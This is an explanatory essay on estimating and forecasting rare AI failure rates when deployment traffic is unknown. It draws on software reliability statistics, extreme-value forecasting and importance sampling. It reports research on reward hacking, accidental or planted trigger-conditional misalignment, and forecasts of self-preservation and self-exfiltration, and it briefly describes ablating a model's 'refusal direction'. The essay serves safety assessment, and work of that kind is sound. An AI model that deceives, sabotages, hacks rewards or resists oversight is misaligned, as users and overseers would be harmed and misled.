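# Claims about rare AI failures when deployment traffic is unknown and changing

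## What does a failure rate refer to?

The failure rate of an AI model is the probability that the model produces an unwanted output on an input from a stated source. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, estimate this rate before release by running the model on test inputs and calculating the fraction of outputs that are unwanted. After release, users send different inputs, and these inputs keep changing as users find new uses and developers connect the model to new tools.

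The failure count from the tests applies only to the test inputs. A developer wants to know the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after testing and fixing, and much of that depends on inputs nobody has seen yet. Almost any sensible test will reveal a model that misbehaves on one message in fifty. Rare failures are the problem, above all when a model deceives users or sabotages their work only on certain unusual inputs, even though nobody trained it to do so on purpose.

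### The definition and its parts

Write D for a probability distribution over inputs, that is, a list of the possible inputs together with how likely each one is. The failure rate on D is then

p(D) = P(x drawn from D, output drawn from the model given x: the output fails)

A failure rate has no definite meaning until someone specifies D, the unit that x stands for, the definition of failure, and the grader that applies that definition to each output.

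D can be the evaluation distribution, from which the testers draw their inputs, or the deployment distribution, which covers the inputs the model receives in real use over a stated period. The period matters because last March's traffic and next March's traffic are different distributions. Even a rate measured on real traffic usually covers only part of that traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, and left out temporary chats, employee and enterprise traffic, everything sent through the programming interface, and any conversation with a file attached. They state that their estimates best represent this filtered traffic. If a company runs the same model through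 the programming interface, its traffic is outside D, and it can learn little from the measured rate.

A failure rate can be per message, conversation, task or user, and converting between these units takes an extra assumption. Suppose a model fails on 1 message in 100,000 and a conversation has 20 messages. If failures are independent, about 1 conversation in 5,000 contains one. If failures instead affect every message in a conversation or none, the figure is 1 in 100,000. Engineers of safety-critical systems have long had this problem. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that flight-control software is most likely to cause a safety-related failure at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. For an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong,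 the paper suggests the probability of failure per demand.

A failure rate also has to be multiplied by the volume of use before anyone can judge whether it is small. The best-known requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

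Failure is harder to define for a language model than for most software because there is no complete specification to compare the output with. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies how often models would give out instructions for making dangerous substances. It uses three stand-ins for that harm, which give three rates for the same model on the same queries. The first is the probability that the model produces one particular harmful sentence, the second is the probability of a telling keyword at the right place in that sentence, and the third is the probability that the keyword appears anywhere in a freely sampled answer. The first two take little compute, while the third takes the most but is closest to the actual harm.

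Someone, or more often another model, then has to apply the definition. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 models with a fixed written instruction as graders. They describe their rates as outputs of that measurement procedure, which they had validated but say "may be imperfect". This caveat matters for rare failures because a grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 10,000 will give a rate of about 1 in 10,000 for a model that never fails.

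One of their results is a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 for "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns credit in training without doing what the developers wanted. Stated in full, the result is that for every 100,000 user turns sampled from the filtered portion of ChatGPT traffic during GPT-5.4's deployment, a fixed grader labelled about 35 of the model's replies as calculator hacking. Because they sampled turns rather than conversations, a conversation with fifty turns counts fifty times as much as a conversation with one.

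### Two sources of chance

The definition contains two random draws. Users determine the input, and the model then samples an output, so the same input can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a fixed input produces the behaviour in question that input's elicitation probability. The failure rate is the average elicitation probability over inputs drawn from D.

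Research on rare failures often isolates one of the two draws, the input or the output. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) holds the input fixed and estimates how often the model produces a rare output, for events as rare as one in a billion. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which the input varies and the model always gives its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so only the input is random. A deployed model generally has both kinds of randomness, and very different mixtures of them can produce the same failure rate.

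Two hypothetical models can have the same failure rate of 1 in 10,000 but fail in different ways. Model A always fails on 1 input in 10,000 and never on the rest, while Model B fails with probability 1 in 10,000 on every input. Over 10,000 queries, each model has about a 63% chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. Their other two measures differ between the models, and both depend on a query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a failure. The "behavior frequency" is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, it is 1 in 10,000 for A and zero for B. The "worst-query risk" is the highest elicitation probability in the batch. It is always 1 in 10,000 for B, but it is 1 for A if the batch contains at least one input on which A fails.

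A change in traffic could also move A's failure rate anywhere from zero to one, depending on how often its bad inputs arrive, but it wouldn't change B's, because every input is equally likely to make B fail. So a failure rate depends on D only to the extent that elicitation probabilities differ between inputs, and the rare failures that cause most concern are like A's.

### One model, two rates

A slightly more realistic case has a single feature. Suppose a model fails half the time on inputs with some feature F and never on any other input. Its failure rate is then

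p(D) = ½ × (the probability that an input from D has F)

If F occurs once in 10 million inputs, the rate is 5 in 100 million. If F occurs once in 1,000 inputs, the rate is 5 in 10,000. At 100 million messages a day, the first rate means 5 failures a day and the second means 50,000. The model is the same in both cases, so a developer who reports the first rate and an outside critic who reports the second could both have measured correctly.

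Ordinary changes in use can move traffic from one case to the other. F might be an odd output format that almost nobody requests in a chat window, until a software company builds a popular product that requests it in every call. Or F might be a style of prompt that attackers discover and share. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers both deliberate jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards) and accidental shifts in the inputs, and remarks that "the rarity of a failure is often relative". A test of 100,000 inputs from the first distribution would have a 99% chance of containing no input with F. Any bound on how much the failure rate can change requires a limit on how much the traffic can change.

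### The operational profile

Software engineers worked out most of this before language models existed. "Operational profile" is their term for how often each kind of demand occurs in use. The usual citation is Musa (1993), but *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) had already defined it as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. Musa and Ackerman treated operation as a series of runs, each turning some inputs into outputs, and counted a failure whenever a run's outputs did not conform to the requirements. Testers would pick test cases in proportion to the profile and continue until a statistical model showed, at a chosen level of confidence, that failures were rare enough. The method required someone to specify both the significant failures and the profile beforehand.

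Musa and Ackerman offered three mathematical models of how failures accumulate, one for software that never changes and two for software under repair. All three assume that the operational profile stays the same. Their example of unchanging software was the software permanently installed in a computer terminal. A constant profile was probably a fair assumption for a terminal, but it is a much worse one for a general-purpose AI model whose users invent new tasks every week.

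Littlewood and Strigini wrote that when people speak loosely of a program's reliability, they really mean "the reliability of the product working in a particular environment". They observed that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others. They also said that nobody could use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another, because nobody knew how to characterise the "stress" that an environment puts on software. An engineer can test a bridge under a heavy load and infer that it is safe under a lighter one. That inference doesn't carry over to software, which maps inputs to outputs discontinuously and fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than on too much of any one thing.

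A correctly certified reliability figure can therefore stop being valid even if the program's code doesn't change. Wohlin, of the Lund Institute of Technology, raised this problem for testing based on operational profiles, noting that usage changes when a company adds services or users start to behave differently, and that the figure then needs to be certified again.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, carried the idea over to neural networks. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and write the overall failure probability as a weighted sum,

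λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

where λᵢ is the probability of a misclassification within cell i and Opᵢ is the share of real inputs that land in that cell. The example with feature F is the same formula with two cells. It separates what belongs to the model (roughly, the λs) from what belongs to the world (the Ops), though the separation is complete only if a cell's λ stays put when the mix of inputs inside the cell changes.

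Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method on points in a unit square, which they cut into 62,500 cells, but text has no such obvious grid. They also acknowledge that a data set may not represent the operational profile, since developers tend to collect training data in balanced amounts, especially when they don't know the profile or expect it to change.

### Dispositions that nobody planted

The model with feature F has a rare input-conditional disposition, which is a tendency to misbehave only on a small set of inputs.

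Researchers sometimes plant such a tendency on purpose, for instance by training a model to misbehave whenever a certain string of characters appears. F is then easy to specify. Anyone who knows the string can search the logs to find how often it occurs, and can test the model on a few hundred inputs containing it to find how often the model fails on them. The failure rate is the product of these two numbers. When ordinary training produces the tendency by accident, nobody has specified F, so neither number is available.

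Released models have some accidental dispositions, mostly harmless. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report this case in *Chunky Post-Training* and attribute it to patterns that slip into training data unnoticed. For example, if the prompts in a coding data set happen to use formal language, a model may learn to answer formal language with code. When they reworded the prompts their search had found, the failure rate dropped only slightly. So these triggers are regions of similar inputs rather than exact strings, and the boundaries of those regions are unknown.

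Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to generic questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", a prompt that has nothing to do with recipes. In another experiment they used inoculation prompting, which adds to the bad training examples a prompt presenting the bad behaviour as acceptable. Afterwards, prompts of a similar form set off misaligned behaviour, including some with the opposite meaning, so anyone trying to describe F by its meaning would have got it wrong.

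Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are small and artificial. The researchers also knew where to look because they had added the poisonous recipes themselves. A developer looking for an accidental disposition has no such hint, and searching the training data for bad examples may not provide one. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training sample was acceptable in its own domain, but fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers on gender-equality questions from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. The models had applied behaviour that was acceptable in one context to another where it was inappropriate.

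### Other forms of claim

Some percentages in this literature are not failure rates on traffic. Murray and colleagues report that 100% of their search's outputs for Haiku 4.5 showed unwarranted refusals, but those outputs were 75 prompts the search had selected for provoking such refusals. The figure is evidence about what a search for failures can find. There are also other ways to state risk without referring to traffic.

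A distribution-relative rate is a claim such as "on conversations sampled from last month's traffic, the model fails less than once in 100,000". A search-effort claim is that a described search, with a stated budget and access to the model, found no failure of a stated kind. A worst-case bound is meant to hold for every input in a stated domain, however rare the input.

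## How low a rate can tests without a failure establish?

In the most favourable case for testing, a developer can draw test inputs at random from the deployment distribution. Even then, the number of tests limits how low a failure rate the developer can claim.

### The zero-failure bound

If a model fails with probability p on a random input, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the smaller this chance. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance has dropped to 5%:

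(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

After 300,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 1 in 100,000. At 100 million messages a day, a model that fails at that rate produces 1,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the developer can't determine that from these tests. One failure among the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need around 474,000 tests to make the same claim.

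The 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model's rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the tests.

A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. To establish a bound of one expected failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, which is three days of traffic with every reply graded. In general, establishing that the expected number of failures over N uses is below one takes about 3N tests without a failure. Testing a language model on a message takes roughly as much computation as answering that message for a user, so a developer needs a lot of computation to test more messages than its users send.

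Published test sets are much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looked at eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. Passing all 2,100 bounds a model's failure rate at about 1 in 700, and a model that fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 would pass them all 81% of the time. Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. With 520 prompts, a model that fails once in 1,000 is 0.77 times as likely to come out clean as a model that fails once in 2,000, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart.

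### How long a clean record can be expected to last

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability for the failure rate itself, but it needs a prior, a probability distribution describing what someone believed about the rate before the tests. If the prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the probability that the rate exceeds x after n clean tests is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. The 95% bound is again about 3/n. Under the same prior, the chance that the next m inputs will also produce no failure is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

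Littlewood and Strigini derived the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, and used the prior p(λ) = 1, which gives equal weight to every rate from zero upwards. This prior is "improper", meaning that its total weight is infinite, but it becomes an ordinary probability distribution once the test data come in. If the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it survives a further time t is

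t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So there is an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures, and a 1 in 11 chance that a period ten times as long will be. A chatbot that has passed 300,000 tests and then receives 100 million messages a day has an even chance of getting through about the first four minutes without a failure, and about a 0.3% chance of getting through the first day.

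Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is rather unrealistic. A developer usually knows something about how a system was built, so it could be reasonable to start out more optimistic. They therefore also calculated how optimistic an observer would have to be before testing to accept the software afterward. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the software has run for a thousand hours without failing. In one of their examples, the test raises the observer's estimate of that chance to 50% only if the estimate was already 45.8% beforehand.

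A strong prior does save some testing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, discuss self-driving cars, for which the usual comparison is the American average of about one death per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than this takes 275 million miles without a death. The distance falls to 69 million miles for someone who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than the target. That is a fourfold saving in return for a very strong belief, which itself needs evidence. (A prior that gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero leads to different results, but it requires an argument that the system has no faults of the relevant kind.)

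### Why aircraft software defeated testing

Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made the best-known version of this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years. One failure is too little evidence to distinguish a good system from one ten times worse, so a test with reasonable error rates would take 342 years on the same 10,000 copies.

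Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this. One is a reliability-growth model, which uses the record of failures and repairs during debugging to estimate how reliable the program has become, and extrapolates the trend. They fitted such a model to published data on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. At ten inputs a second, the mission target requires a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input, which the fitted trend would reach after 23 bugs were fixed. But a bug near the end of that sequence causes failures almost as rarely as the target allows, so testers would wait about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug alone. Across the six programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued unchanged far beyond the data.

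The other way to get around the limit on testing is redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. Each version's failure rate is measurable, so the calculation seems to establish an extremely low rate for the system from a feasible number of tests.

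All of this depends on the versions failing independently, and the evidence is against it. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers make similar mistakes, and Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input makes another's more likely. If failures aren't independent, the only way to know how often versions fail together is to measure it, which takes as long as testing the whole system. If versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence could overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

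Bishop and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safety monitors in self-driving cars. How well a monitor protects a particular car depends on the car's own failures. The same problem arises when a second AI model checks the first one's outputs, since the same inputs may be hard for both models.

### Diminishing returns from debugging

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar view of debugging using failure data from a command and control system. After each repair, a growth model estimated the mean time to the next failure. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reprints the data and gives the test times in seconds. Four of the ten rows are enough to see the pattern:

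| Failures so far | Total test time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) | Test time ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and reduces the failure rate by less. In more extreme data from some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

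There is good reason to expect the same pattern in a language model if its developer trains away each bad behaviour that testers find. The remaining failures will then mostly be those that tests rarely trigger.

Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message still held. Some requirements had become even stricter: the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the one at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Faster and cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but they thought this mostly shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the means of recognising a failure were trustworthy. They also explained that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends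 on the system and on how much testing people can pay for. Their 1993 paper had not set a general limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, though it was commonly read that way.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes independent tests, a perfect grader, a model that doesn't change, and test inputs that match deployment.

A developer who draws single messages at random from a very large pool of traffic gets independent tests, even if the failures cluster in a few kinds of input. Tests built from templates are not independent, because variants of one prompt tend to pass or fail together. Kaur considers a case with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template. By a standard approximation, 300,000 such prompts are equivalent to about 88,000 independent ones, which raises the bound from 1 in 100,000 to about 3.4 in 100,000. Sampling several replies to the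 same prompt has a similar problem. If a model always fails on certain inputs and never on others, a second reply gives no new information.

Tests without a failure provide almost no evidence of a low failure rate if their outcomes depend strongly enough on one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider an extreme case in which every test has the same outcome as the one before. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would then pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 0.9999. They also model an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that successive outcomes are positively correlated. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that doubt, tests without a failure at first increase confidence in the system, but confidence later falls towards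 zero because an enormously long run of passes starts to suggest correlated tests more than a reliable system. This is a worst case, and a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that the effect of assuming independence ranges from almost nothing to far too much to ignore.

If the grader detects a fraction s of failures, the bound rises to 3/(sn). A grader that detects half of them doubles the bound, and one that detects a tenth raises it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. For a kind of failure that the grader never detects, s is zero and the tests establish nothing about its rate. This is a serious worry with deception or subtle sabotage, where a failure may look like a good answer.

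The model also has to stay the same. Littlewood points out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be. He conservatively advises treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the clean tests since the last repair. For a language model, this would mean starting again after every round of training, including training meant to fix a failure the tests found. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying over evidence from before a change, but they rely on assumptions such as that the change was an improvement. That assumption is hard to justify for retraining, which can alter behaviour unrelated to its target.

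If the test inputs don't match those in deployment, the bound applies only to the evaluation distribution, and a result with no failures does not by itself bound the failure rate in deployment, as Kaur notes.

### When a modest rate is enough

Many systems don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and testing can establish more modest rates. A run of 299 independent tests without a failure can bound a rate at 1%, and seven of Kaur's eight test sets are at least that large. For 99% confidence, Littlewood calls for about 4,600 failure-free demands to establish a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and 46,000 for 1 in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the reactor shutdown software at Sizewell B after the station had received its licence.

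The original requirement for that software was 1 in 10,000. The experts who assessed it before licensing agreed that their evidence supported only 1 in 1,000, and a review of the whole plant's safety case found that this was enough. The weaker figure was sufficient partly because a much simpler, hard-wired system backed up the software, and partly because a protection system acts only on rare demands.

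A chatbot that miscounts or wrongly refuses a request 1,000 times a day may still be worth using, so 300,000 tests without a failure could be plenty for such failures. That is far too few tests for a failure that would be catastrophic even once, unless something outside the model reliably prevents the harm.

Bishop and colleagues suggest claiming less about the future instead. A developer could aim for a 90% chance of no accident during a limited period, release the system on a small scale, and extend its use as it continues to run without failure. Bishop and colleagues' method avoids committing to a single prior, but Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of the numbers. For a 90% chance, it allows a further period one-ninth as long as the failure-free record, so 300,000 tests without a failure would support a release of about 33,000 messages.

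## Can failures too rare to observe be forecast from small tests?

When a model refuses a dangerous request in a test, the failure count stays at zero whether the model would refuse that request every time or would comply once in 500 tries. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the difference between these cases to forecast failures that no test has shown yet. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the failure. They then measure how fast the highest probabilities rise as they add queries, and extend that trend to the number of queries they expect after release.

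### From test queries to a forecast

The simplest way to measure an elicitation probability is to send the same query many times and calculate the fraction of bad replies. If the bad reply is one particular sentence, one pass through the model is enough to calculate its exact probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence.

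P(n) is the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n reaches. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is a rough estimate of P(1,000), and the tenth highest is a rough estimate of P(100). The test is too small to estimate P(100,000) directly, so that value has to be extrapolated.

Jones and colleagues start by converting each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

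using natural logarithms. More dangerous queries have higher scores: p = 10⁻⁶ gives about −2.6, p = 10⁻⁴ gives −2.2 and p = 0.5 gives 0.4. A score can be any number, and every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

They then make an assumption about the highest scores. It comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Its main theorem is about the largest of many independent draws from one distribution. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of only three shapes. If the shape is the one called Gumbel, the share of draws above a high value falls exponentially as the value rises. So if S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high enough scores

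log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. On a plot of log S against the score, the tail is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. To find the score Q that 1 query in n exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n:

log(1/n) = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a

Converting the score back to a probability gives

−log P(n) = e^(−Q) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

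Because a is negative, −log P(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 1-in-1,000 query has one of 10⁻⁴. In powers of ten, −log p has gone from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third per tenfold increase. The next values are 2.67 and 1.78, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.002 at 1 in 10,000 and 0.017 at 1 in 100,000. In a release of 100,000 similar queries, the worst one would produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, even though the worst queries in the test did so about once in 10,000. (The paper prints the solution for Q with the opposite sign on b. This must be a slip, since in this example it would give 0.99 at 1 in 10,000.)

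The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the top 1-in-1,000 query had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast at 1 in 100,000 would be about 0.0003, fifty times lower. Fitting ten points instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result still depends on which queries are in the test. They also acknowledge that a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight.

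The choice of the Gumbel shape is also partly a guess. The theorem allows two other shapes, and Jones and colleagues argue for this one by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as training increases. They expected a similar pattern because drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a little like optimising for a bad output. A straight line also implies that any large enough set of queries will include one that produces the behaviour almost every time. If the true elicitation probabilities level off below 1, a long enough extrapolation will be too high.

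### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments were about misuse. Jones and colleagues chose 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each substance, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries trying to extract one piece of dangerous information. They removed queries that already contained the answer. They then drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecasts with the actual values. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models underlying them.

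A comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, which assumes that −log p is log-normally distributed. The straight-line method missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, and the log-normal method by 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal ones 72% of the time.

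The straight-line forecasts missed by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have missed by several orders of magnitude. Anthropic's summary of the work by Jones and colleagues gives a higher figure, 86%, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the straight-line method's average miss from about 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3, but barely improved the log-normal method.

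The log-normal method was much worse than the straight line at forecasting how many queries would exceed a set probability of producing a telling keyword, when such queries were too rare to expect in the test. Its forecasts were off by 3.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.8 for the straight line. They also got worse with more data, presumably because the extra data improved the fit to ordinary queries, which have little to do with the extremes.

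All these results use a fixed sentence or keyword as a stand-in for harm. In a smaller experiment closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with at most 10,000 queries in the simulated deployment. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which some deployment query had an elicitation probability above one half but no test query did.

In separate experiments, Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model copying itself or important information elsewhere). They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job such as sales or legal advice, and used them while asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer each. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared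 with 0.12 for the log-normal method. These are differences between probabilities, so they can't be compared with the 1.7 orders of magnitude for misuse. On questions where no test prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which are the ones where a developer would need a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. When they averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

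The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test, because checking a forecast requires running all the deployment queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on the same plot, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. When the researchers used the method to decide which model should generate attack queries, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so with longer extrapolations.

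The forecasts also have no error bars, which Jones and colleagues leave to later work. A zero-failure bound is much weaker for the same number of tests, but it needs no assumption about the shape of the tail.

### Importance sampling

A researcher can try to estimate a tiny probability directly, instead of extrapolating, by making the rare event common and then correcting for that change. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the problem of estimating such probabilities for language models and called it low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some yes-or-no property, over a precisely defined input distribution, when the property is too rare to find by random sampling.

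One approach is importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from a different distribution D′, under which failures are more frequent, and gives each failure a weight to compensate:

p(D) = average over x drawn from D′ of [D(x)/D′(x)] × (1 if x fails, 0 if not)

In the earlier example, feature F occurs once in 10 million inputs and makes the model fail half the time, so random tests would need about 20 million inputs to show one failure on average. A researcher could instead build a test in which half the inputs have F. Inputs with F are then 5 million times more common in the test than in D, so each failure counts as one five-millionth of a failure. The model will fail on about 250 of 1,000 test inputs, which makes the estimated failure rate 250 ÷ 5,000,000 ÷ 1,000, or 5 in 100 million. This is correct, but the researcher had to know about F to build the test.

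Wu and Hilton's methods have to find something like F by themselves. They tested the methods on very small language models, with one, two and four layers, by estimating how often random input from one of eight simple distributions makes a given token the model's top choice. They picked tokens whose true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured those probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, and gave each method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs of the model. One of their two importance samplers uses gradients to measure how much each input token raises the target's score, and samples the helpful tokens more often. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The first did better on the smallest model and the second on the larger ones.

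*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to a model's replies instead of its inputs to estimate the elicitation probability of a single query. Jones and colleagues had mostly used stand-ins for this probability because sampling took too much compute. To show that such probabilities matter, Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five open models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always gave its most probable reply, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

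A judge model labelled these replies, and its false alarms add up over 10,000 replies per request. If it wrongly flagged 1 refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged reply even if the model always refused. The share for Olmo-3-7B was far lower, so the judge's false alarm rate on that model's replies must have been lower than 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model to avoid sampling 10,000 replies. They compute the average difference between the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on harmful and harmless requests, call this a "refusal direction", and partly remove it while the copy runs. The copy complies far more often. They sample from it and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. Removing too much of the direction makes the estimate erratic, because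 the copy then writes replies that the original almost never would. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

Angell and colleagues checked these estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request. If the probability of a harmful reply is 1 in 10,000, that many samples will include only about one on average. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low for plain sampling to confirm.

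Another model also reworded each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For Microsoft's Phi-4, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated elicitation probability of about 1 in a million. A rewording that asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently" had an estimated probability of 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. A low elicitation probability for one query therefore shows little about the probability for another query with the same meaning.

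Still, results from a large set of queries can help predict results for similar ones. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and used it to predict results for the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the predicted chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were close, but rewordings of the same request probably ended up on both sides of the split, which makes the task easier than predicting new requests. The formula also gives new queries no chance of exceeding the highest value in the test set, unless it is combined with an assumption about the tail like the one Jones and colleagues make.

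### Estimates without a failing example

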